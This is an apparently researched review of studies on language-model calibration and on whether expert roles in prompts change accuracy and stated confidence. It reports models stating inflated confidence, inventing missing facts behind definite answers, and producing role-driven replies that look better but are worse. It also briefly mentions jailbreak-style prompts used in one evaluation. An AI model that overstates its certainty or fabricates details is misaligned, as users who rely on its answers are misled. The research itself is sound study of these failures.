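# Does telling a language model it is an expert damage its calibration?

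## What is calibration, and how well calibrated are language models with no role assigned?

Calibration is how closely confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of every 100 days when she gives an 80% chance of rain. The idea applies to anyone or anything that attaches a degree of certainty to its answers. Since 2022, a growing body of research has applied it to large language models, the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

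Many people begin a request to a language model by giving it an expert role, with a sentence like "You are a world-class physicist". This sentence gives the model no information about physics, but it may change the wording of the reply and therefore how certain the reply sounds. If the model sounds more certain without being right more often, its calibration may suffer. Whether it does depends on how well calibrated the model was without a role, which varies widely between models.

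A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers often put an expert role in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed before the user's first message, but users can also type one themselves. Because the role stays in the text, it can influence every later token, including those that express the model's confidence. To isolate the role's effect, experimenters compare the results with a no-role baseline, which is the same model on the same task with no role assigned.

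### Five signs of confidence

The most direct sign is stated confidence, the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice answer, and explained in the prompt that 100 meant complete certainty and 25 a random guess among four options. This method works with any model that can follow the instruction. But the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect how the prompt is framed.

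A model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it computes for each token. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the answer belongs, rescaled them to sum to 1, and used the largest as the model's confidence. Many commercial services do not disclose token probabilities. In longer answers, these probabilities also reflect phrasing more than truth. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". The sentence is false, but each token can have a high probability because every word fits naturally with its neighbours.

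An experimenter can estimate a model's confidence from its text alone by asking the same question several times and counting the share of replies that match the original answer. If seven of ten replies match, the confidence is 0.7. The main weakness of this method is that a model that makes the same mistake all ten times gets a confidence of 1.0.

Hedges such as "probably" or "it may be" are closest to how people convey doubt in conversation, but they are hard to turn into numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere between 17% and 89%.

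The last sign is abstention, which *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines as a response that refrains from answering the question directly. The definition covers replies that say "I don't know", give caveats or point out a missing detail, so some heavily hedged answers count as abstentions.

These signs can conflict within a single reply. A model may write "95% sure" beside an answer that it gives in only half of repeated attempts. Terranova and colleagues compared four of the signs in 23 open models of small to medium size, using the same multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by agreement among samples, hedges, and written percentages. When the researchers removed the answer options and let a smaller group of models reply freely, hedges did somewhat better than token probabilities, though both did badly.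 Asking for a hedge also affected the other measurements. The average gap between token probability and accuracy was 0.11 under a plain prompt and 0.28 under a prompt that asked for hedged wording and gave examples of it. An experiment that measures only one sign under an expert role therefore doesn't show how the role affected the others.

### How researchers score confidence

Let pᵢ be the model's confidence in answer i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest summary over N answers is the signed gap:

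G = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

The gap, G, is average confidence minus accuracy. A positive G means overconfidence and a negative G means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model that is much too sure on half the questions and much too unsure on the other half can have a gap of zero.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, removes some of that cancelling. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and average the differences without regard to sign:

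ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, aₖ is the share of them that are right, and cₖ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by an average of ten percentage points across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. ECE varies with the number and width of the bins, so figures from different papers are hard to compare closely.

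The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given at 50% confidence scores 0.25, and one given at 95% scores about 0.90. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because the expected score is lowest only when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right.

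Discrimination is a separate quality. It concerns whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the average level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. If c⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and c⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one, then:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1 and chance gives 0.5. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a method that assigned 50% to every answer in a collection where half of the answers were right. Its ECE was 0.00, its Brier score 0.25 and its AUROC 0.50, so it was perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. A method that ranks answers well but gives inflated probabilities is easier to repair, since recalibration can correct the probabilities with a formula fitted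 to past answers.

### When added confidence does damage

Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer the same confidence, c. On the right answers the squared error is (1 − c)², and on the wrong ones it is c². The Brier score is therefore:

0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c² = 0.21 + (c − 0.7)²

The 0.21 comes from the mixture of right and wrong answers and doesn't depend on c. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration. If an expert role raises c without changing accuracy, the score can get worse or better. Raising c from 0.80 to 0.90 worsens the score from 0.22 to 0.25. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.75 improves the score from 0.22 to 0.2125, even though the model goes from underconfident to slightly overconfident.

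The same reasoning extends to a model whose confidence varies from answer to answer. If a role adds a fixed amount d to every pᵢ, and none of them reaches 1, the Brier score changes by d² + 2dG. If the model starts out calibrated or overconfident, G is zero or positive, so any rise in confidence worsens the score. If it starts out underconfident, the rise improves the score as long as d is less than twice the shortfall. In the example, where confidence is 0.60 and accuracy is 0.70, any rise of less than 0.20 would improve the score.

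Discrimination stays the same because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the answers. An actual role might raise some confidences more than others or change which answers are right, in which case the formula would not apply. But the formula does show why we can't tell from the size of a rise in confidence whether it damaged calibration unless we know the baseline.

### Stated confidence from 2023 to 2026

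Early measurements showed clear overconfidence. In 2023 Xiong and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. Most of the models' stated confidence levels were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, but their accuracy was much lower. Confidence scores were also poor at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. In one comparison, methods using only the model's text had an AUROC of 0.522, barely above chance, and methods using its internal probabilities reached only 0.605.

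Part of the explanation may be post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They first train the model on examples of instructions and good replies, then on human preferences between replies. Often a second program, the reward model, learns those preferences and scores new replies. Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. Training on such scores pushes a model towards plain, unhedged statements.

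The effect on numbers is more mixed. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the first step of post-training, improved the calibration of confidence expressed in words or percentages. It worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved their discrimination. Before instruction tuning, a model is bad at following a request for a confidence score, so its stated confidence has a lot of room to improve, while its token probabilities are already well calibrated and can get worse.

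Later tests found that models were not always overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, the newest from 2025, in a preregistered study, meaning that they fixed the plan in advance. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct, and nearly all were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

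Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty while holding everything else constant. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, when the correct figure was 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, they stated 80.5%, when the correct figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose too little as the margin widened, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect in humans.

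A role that raised confidence by ten percentage points on every question would bring average confidence close to actual accuracy on the easy version and push it further away on the hard version. Experiments that test expert roles only on hard questions are therefore likely to find that any rise in confidence harms calibration, while experiments on easy questions might find that it helps.

LifeEval also compared five reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, with six ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability of being right, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models.

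ffrench-Constant and colleagues found a wider spread among fifteen models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. Their 200 questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always wrote 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both achieved 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a score of 0.367 despite answering 55% of the questions correctly, and it was among the newest models in the group.

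Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. It is the clearest case of a model that could be better calibrated if it were somewhat more confident, though the benchmark doesn't show that an expert role would raise its confidence by the right amount. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to write 25%, the figure the prompt had given for a guess, but were right more often than that. Their underconfidence on these questions may be partly due to the prompt's wording.

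Models are less well calibrated when writing proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a task in which models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. The best calibrated were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, each with an average calibration error of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5, with 0.13. At the highest level of confidence, GPT-5.2's error fell to 0.008, which means those answers were nearly as reliable as it indicated. Most of its miscalibration was in answers it gave with less confidence.

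Two studies from the autumn of 2026 used newer models and harder tasks. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions, with three attempts at each. When the folder held only the documents that contained the answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in every answer. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of its answers were right. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. Its answers with at least 90% confidence averaged 94.5% confidence, and 94.8% of them were right, but in a group of 20 answers with around 86% confidence, only 65% were right. When irrelevant documents were added to the folder, Fable 5 became mildly overconfident, by 4.6 percentage points, in the answers it gave at least 90% confidence.

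The test is small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Both models were therefore probably somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest, and GPT-5.6-sol somewhat less overconfident. Sánchez reports that, across all six models, a provisional regrading reduced the share of wrong answers that had a confidence of 80 or more from 72% to about 50%.

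GPT-5.6-sol comes close to the constant-confidence model of the worked example. With c at 0.985 and accuracy at 0.829, the Brier score is about 0.166. If an expert role pushed every answer to 100% confidence, the score would rise only to 0.171. A model with this accuracy and confidence so close to 100% is already badly calibrated, and a role has little room to make its stated numbers worse. An experiment on such a model could find almost no effect of the role, but that wouldn't show that the model is well calibrated.

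The largest gap between predicted and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. They then removed five problems with faulty wording and eight that already had solutions, two of which the model had found while preparing the list, leaving 87. The forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found nine, each with a machine-checked proof. Solving nine is an extraordinary mathematical result, but the forecasts were very poor. Their ECE was 0.513 and their Brier score was 0.351, whereas forecasting 50% for every problem would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

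The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. Mathematicians could have used the ranking to decide how to allocate computing time, as long as they ignored the probabilities themselves. The way the problems were selected probably inflates the overconfidence, because a model that picks problems by its own estimate of success will tend to pick those whose chances it has overrated. The study has no forecasts below 50% for comparison.

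### Do hedges follow internal confidence?

Most readers never ask for a confidence percentage and judge a reply by its tone. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. According to Ulmer and colleagues, ChatGPT got 67% of its answers wrong, hedged in 7.5% of them and never declined to answer.

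A model could also use hedges consistently but with its own meanings. If it always used "perhaps" with answers it gives reliably, a user could learn to read the word as a sign of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this weaker requirement on thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and eleven sets of questions. They instructed each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For every sentence, they drew further replies to the same question and had another model judge how many contradicted it. They used the share that did not contradict the sentence as the measure of internal confidence. They then averaged this measure over all sentences with a given hedge and compared the result with the model's behaviour on new questions.

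The values held up fairly well within one set of questions but drifted across sets. GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and 0.26 on questions from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all fell within a narrow band of internal confidence, which left little room for error and also meant that the hedges differed little in meaning. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had counted as a separate category. Without those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B.

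Whether a model hedges carries some information about its internal confidence, but its choice between "probably" and "possibly" carries much less. Counting hedges with and without an expert role measures how assured the replies sound, and detecting any other change requires a second measurement. Internal confidence here means agreement among a model's sampled answers, which is a limited measure because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

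Models also hedge differently depending on the social setting. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions and varied only the relationship described in the prompt, such as an employee answering a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator. In the neutral version, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. Under a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen before a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. Calibration varied widely between settings, with errors of up to 44%. Because the questions didn't change, these differences came from the setting, though the models tested were mostly smaller or older ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

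### When models decline to answer

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled the broadest test of abstention, with 20 sets of questions that include more than 35,000 questions with no proper answer. Some of these rest on a false premise, some concern things nobody has found out, and others omit a necessary fact. For example, a question about how much medicine to give a dog might state the milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers deleted the information needed to solve ordinary problems. They measured how often each model abstained when it should have.

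Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for reasoning made abstention worse, and two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite final answer even where their written working had expressed doubt, so two signs of confidence in the same reply disagreed. A carefully worded system prompt could raise abstention, so abstention depends on instructions as well as on knowledge. The models in this study, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so its figures don't show how well current models abstain.

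Abstaining protects users from errors but leaves questions unanswered, so more abstention is not always better. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the items they were asked about. Llama gave false descriptions for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions.

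Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research on the Arctic. Every question came in two versions. One offered the right answer, three wrong ones and the option to abstain. The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. When the right answer was available, abstention rates were 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra, 0.2% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, about 6% for the Gemini models, between 36% and 49% for the Claude models, and 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised these rates by only 5 percentage points on average. The rise was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at around 11 points each.

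Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as an error. This is harsh, because a model that knows nothing about an obscure finding should abstain whether or not the right answer is listed, so its results should differ little between the versions. This reasoning does not excuse the models that almost never abstained, such as ChatGPT 5.6 Terra, which picked a false option in roughly nine cases out of ten or more when every option was false.

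## Does an expert role make the answers more accurate?

An expert role could raise a model's confidence without harming its calibration if it also made the model right more often. If the role raises average confidence by d and accuracy by g, the gap G (average confidence minus accuracy) changes by d − g. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence therefore leaves G unchanged if accuracy rises by the same amount, but increases G by ten points if accuracy stays the same.

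AI companies' advice implies that an expert role helps. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, cite a Google guide that tells users to "assign a role", an Anthropic template that begins "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and an OpenAI example, "You are a world-class Python developer". They tested whether such roles improve accuracy.

### Matched, mismatched and ignorant roles

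Basil and colleagues, most of them at the Wharton School, gave six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, questions from two difficult multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the subject score 65% and skilled outsiders with full web access score 34%. The researchers also used 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question.

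The study tested twelve versions of the prompt. One assigned no role, and eight told the model it was a world-class expert in a field such as physics, law or history. The other three said it was a layperson, a young child, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

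On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. With several dozen combinations of role and model, an occasional gain can arise by chance, and Basil and colleagues treat this one as a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles brought no significant gain in five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better under all five expert roles reported for that test, including a gain of 8.9 points as an engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such benefit.

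The ignorant roles did more harm. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's. The models evidently responded to their roles, so the expert roles' lack of benefit can't be because models ignore roles. A role can lower accuracy by suppressing right answers that a model would otherwise give, but it can't supply facts that the model never learned.

A mismatched expert role can also stop a model from answering. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise.

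Basil and colleagues kept the standard GPQA system prompt, which calls the model "a very intelligent assistant". Their baseline therefore already contained some flattery, and the experiment measured only the effect of adding a claim of expertise.

Earlier work found similar results with weaker models. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, using open models from four families. No role led to significantly more accurate answers than asking the question alone. Roles that matched the question's subject led to more accurate answers than roles that did not, but only by about 0.4 percentage points.

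Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that expert roles had a small advantage in some narrow subjects. Averaged over seven models, the psychologist role ranked first on psychology questions and the no-role baseline ranked third. On health questions, the baseline ranked first and the healthcare roles averaged about 59th. Across all of MMLU, no expert role beat the baseline.

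Some models were also much more sensitive to roles than others. Across three tests, the gap between the best and worst of 162 roles was 20.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.6 points for GPT-4. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, describes the same trend in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. He says that when language models first came out, people assumed roles would help a great deal, "but it matters less today".

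### Roles that describe the question

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable evidence from a controlled comparison in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with 21,575 questions in all. Some roles stayed the same for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in math". A separate model wrote the others, producing three increasingly specific roles for each question. For a question about a collision between two carts, these might be an expert in physics, one in classical mechanics and one in elastic collisions.

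Accuracy improved or showed no significant change on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role, but many of those tasks showed no detectable gain. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B with roles at the middle level of precision, where accuracy rose significantly on 37% of tasks and fell on none. With the most precise roles, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%.

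Luz de Araujo and colleagues pooled all models and tasks and found that the fixed roles had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. Only the roles written for individual questions produced significant gains, mainly at the two more precise levels. Each step up in precision added about 0.8 percentage points.

The precise roles contain information that a general claim of expertise does not. "Elastic collisions" identifies the part of physics needed to answer the question. Another task required models to answer from a passage that contradicted known facts. One sample role for it described an expert in applying such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is in effect an instruction for the task. These gains may therefore come from the description of the problem. An experiment could test this by keeping the same topic words in the prompt and removing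 the claim of expertise.

Irrelevant details also affected accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours and recorded the worst result in each group. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. If adding an expert role changes accuracy, that is therefore weak evidence that the expertise caused the change, unless the experiment also tests other sentences for comparison.

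### Recall and presentation

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) proposes that the effect of a role depends on whether the model acquired the relevant ability in pretraining or post-training. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text. They learn tone, format and when to refuse in post-training. The paper argues that roles strengthen what models learned in post-training but interfere with the recall of facts, possibly because a role pushes the model towards following instructions and away from remembering.

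The researchers tested six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a minimal role such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a role description of about 150 tokens.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories, another model scored the replies from 1 to 10. Long role descriptions raised the scores for extracting information (by 0.65), science and engineering (0.60), reasoning (0.40), writing and role-play. They lowered the scores for coding (by 0.65), humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10). Longer descriptions tended to produce larger gains and larger losses. On one set of prompts designed to get round safety training, a long description of a safety monitor raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%.

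In one example, Mistral-7B had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one gives less than 3. In the role of a mathematician, it wrongly counted nine such outcomes.

The evidence for a general loss of recall is weaker than the MMLU figures suggest. Hu and colleagues used the description of a helpful assistant, rather than a matching expert, for social sciences and a mixed group of subjects. Qwen2.5-7B's entire loss of accuracy was in those two groups. In science and humanities, where the model was given a matching expert role, its accuracy was the same to one decimal place with and without the role.

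Llama-3.1-8B lost about 14 points in science and humanities. But its accuracy in social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% that guessing would achieve with four options, so something other than forgetting must have contributed. The scoring method may be responsible. Hu and colleagues counted whichever letter from A to D had the highest token probability as the model's answer, instead of letting it write one. A prompt that disturbs those probabilities can therefore lower the score even if the model could still have explained the right answer. Deleting Llama's default system prompt, without adding any role, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

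The MT-Bench results are also uncertain. Each category has only ten requests, and many of the standard errors are about as large as the gains and losses. The division of tasks into those that use abilities from pretraining and those that use abilities from post-training looks partly fitted to the results, since it puts mathematics in the first group and reasoning in the second.

A more robust finding is that an expert role can make answers look better when they are worse. When Mistral-7B graded its own replies one at a time, it rated the one written as a mathematician higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. A stronger model scored Mistral's mathematics at 9.05 without the role and 6.10 with it. Hu and colleagues attribute Mistral's mistaken ratings to the longer, more elaborate working that the role produced.

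Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, studied newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on open-ended tasks. They took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, made a second version of each without the role, and had a model grade the replies to both versions by the same checklist. Replies with a role scored higher for expert depth in seven of eight models, by 1 to 20 percentage points of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no change. It is unclear whether the role made replies more correct, because the direction of the effect changed when a different model graded them.

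The role also made every model worse at following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. The share of replies that met all of them fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked the replies by fixed rules, so a grading model's preferences could not have affected the result. Following format instructions is one of the main things post-training teaches, so this result conflicts with the idea that roles help with whatever post-training teaches. Ji and colleagues also found more unsupported statistics, names and citations in replies with a role, but the increase was no longer significant after they adjusted for those replies' greater length.

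### Why do some studies report large gains?

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) claim gains of up to 44 points, the largest reported recently, in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven sets of questions, using prompts that told the model to use its knowledge as an expert and to think step by step. They compared these prompts with the question alone and with the question plus "Let's think step by step".

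The 44-point gain came from Gemma3-12B on algebra problems with five answer options, where its accuracy rose from 23.2% without a role to 67.3% with one. The starting figure is close to the 20% expected from guessing, yet the same model solved about 86% of a set of school mathematics problems without a role. Its low baseline is more likely to reflect answers that the automatic grader couldn't read than an inability to do algebra. On a set of common-sense questions, the model's accuracy fell from 85.4% without a role to 51.4% with one.

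Khan and colleagues also report only the best combination of role and wording for each model and test. In the main experiment on the 15 open models, they tried two roles in three positions in the prompt, then compared the best of these six prompts with the better of two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good, a role prompt would score highest 75% of the time by chance. They report that their method beat the better baseline in about two-thirds of cases, so selection alone could explain that success rate.

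Zheng and colleagues deliberately demonstrated the same problem. Accuracy rose greatly when they picked the best of the 162 roles for each question after seeing the results, but most of their methods for predicting the best role in advance did little better than picking one at random. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't check which roles got it right before choosing one.

Studies disagree partly because they compare the expert role with different things. Khan and colleagues replaced "expert" with "amateur" in six models on three tests, and accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons. But an expert role can be better than an amateur role and still be worse than no role. On the common-sense questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 56.4% with its best expert role and lower with the amateur role. It scored 59.2% with only the step-by-step instruction and 68.6% with the plain question. Luz de Araujo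 and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier papers that used roles to improve performance and found that some did not compare the results with those from a prompt without a role.

### How large a gain can the evidence rule out?

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't rule out a real effect too small for the experiment to detect. The 95% confidence intervals that Basil and colleagues give for their two largest gains extend about six percentage points on either side of the estimate. An interval of that width centred on zero would include a gain of five points. Asking each question 25 times removes much of the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 or 300 questions. The Wharton results are therefore stronger evidence against large gains than against small ones.

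*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) gives a much narrower interval for a current model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It compared five system prompts on 4,488 questions from nine scientific tasks. The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant". The others were a one-sentence expert role, a general guide to scientific rigour, a long profile of the matching profession, and a similar profile from an unrelated field. A typical profile is about 2,500 words long and covers the profession's methods, tools and common mistakes as well as its title.

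With the matching profile, accuracy averaged 0.6 percentage points below the baseline (95% interval from 1.5 points below to 0.2 points above). The interval excludes an average gain of more than 0.2 points for this model and these tasks. The unrelated profile did slightly better than the matching one. Kassis works for K-Dense, the organisation that created the profiles, so any resulting bias would more likely have favoured the profiles.

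The full profile scored 0.5 points below the one-sentence role, which puts the one-sentence role about 0.1 points below the baseline. Kassis does not give an interval for the difference between the one-sentence role and the baseline. Larger effects are still possible on individual tasks, since the profile's intervals include gains of up to 2.1 points on a set of difficult graduate-level questions and up to 3.4 points on putting laboratory steps in order.

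A technical fault could have changed the conclusion. On the graduate-level questions, 27.9% of requests with the short baseline prompt failed on the first attempt because of errors at the service running the model, compared with 1.2% of those with the full profile. If Kassis had counted the failures as wrong answers, the profile would have appeared to raise accuracy by 17.6 points. The guide to rigour and the unrelated profile had almost the same advantage, so the advantage came from the length or format of the prompt. After Kassis repeated the failed requests, the difference on these questions was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

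A long profile did reduce the number of problems the model solved when it worked as an agent, running its own analyses of biological data. It solved 46.7% of 60 problems with the profile and 56.7% without it. Much of the difference arose because the software resent the profile at every step, which used up the token allowance sooner. Among the attempts that finished in the first of three runs, the success rate was 87.9% with the profile and 87.8% without it.

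Suppose an expert role raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's average confidence on the nine scientific tasks by ten points. The upper end of the interval for the full profile is a gain of 0.2 points in accuracy. Even with that gain, confidence would have risen by 9.8 points more than accuracy.

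## Does an expert role raise the confidence a model states?

An expert role barely changes accuracy, so its effect on calibration depends on how it changes confidence. The best-known evidence is *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that models claim higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as novices, with little change in accuracy. The conclusion is plausible, but the prompts printed in the paper asked the models to predict how well somebody else would do. Experiments that gave a role to the model itself have had mixed results, and several had no proper no-role baseline.

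### Asking for confidence without the answers

Xu and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from the first half of 2024. They used nine sets of multiple-choice questions, one for each of three difficulty levels in physics, chemistry and biology. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions from GPQA, the collection of graduate-level questions that includes GPQA Diamond.

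Researchers usually have the model write its confidence as a percentage beside each answer. Xu and colleagues suspected that answering interferes with the estimate, so they separated the two. Their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation (AFCE), gives the model the same ten questions in two prompts. One asks only for the answers, and the other asks the model to "estimate how many questions you can answer correctly", from 0 to 10, without answering them. An estimate of seven counts as 70% confidence, which the researchers compare with the share of the ten that the model got right.

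They also tried a quiz format, in which a single prompt asked for ten answers and an estimate of how many were right. These are the average ECEs over the nine sets, in per cent:

| Model | Percentage beside each answer | Quiz format | AFCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's results for the individual sets, as the paper appears to have swapped the averages for Claude and GPT-4o. It reports that AFCE cut GPT-4o's ECE by 58.4% compared with the usual method, but that is Claude's improvement. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 23.2% to 13.2%, a cut of 43%. AFCE still has the lowest average for all three models after the correction.

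AFCE improved calibration mainly on hard questions. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE was 48.5% with the usual method and 16.1% with AFCE. On easy questions, AFCE could make calibration worse because the models underestimated how many answers they would get right. Claude got almost 90% of the college biology questions right, but its ECE there rose from 4.2% to 17.1% with AFCE.

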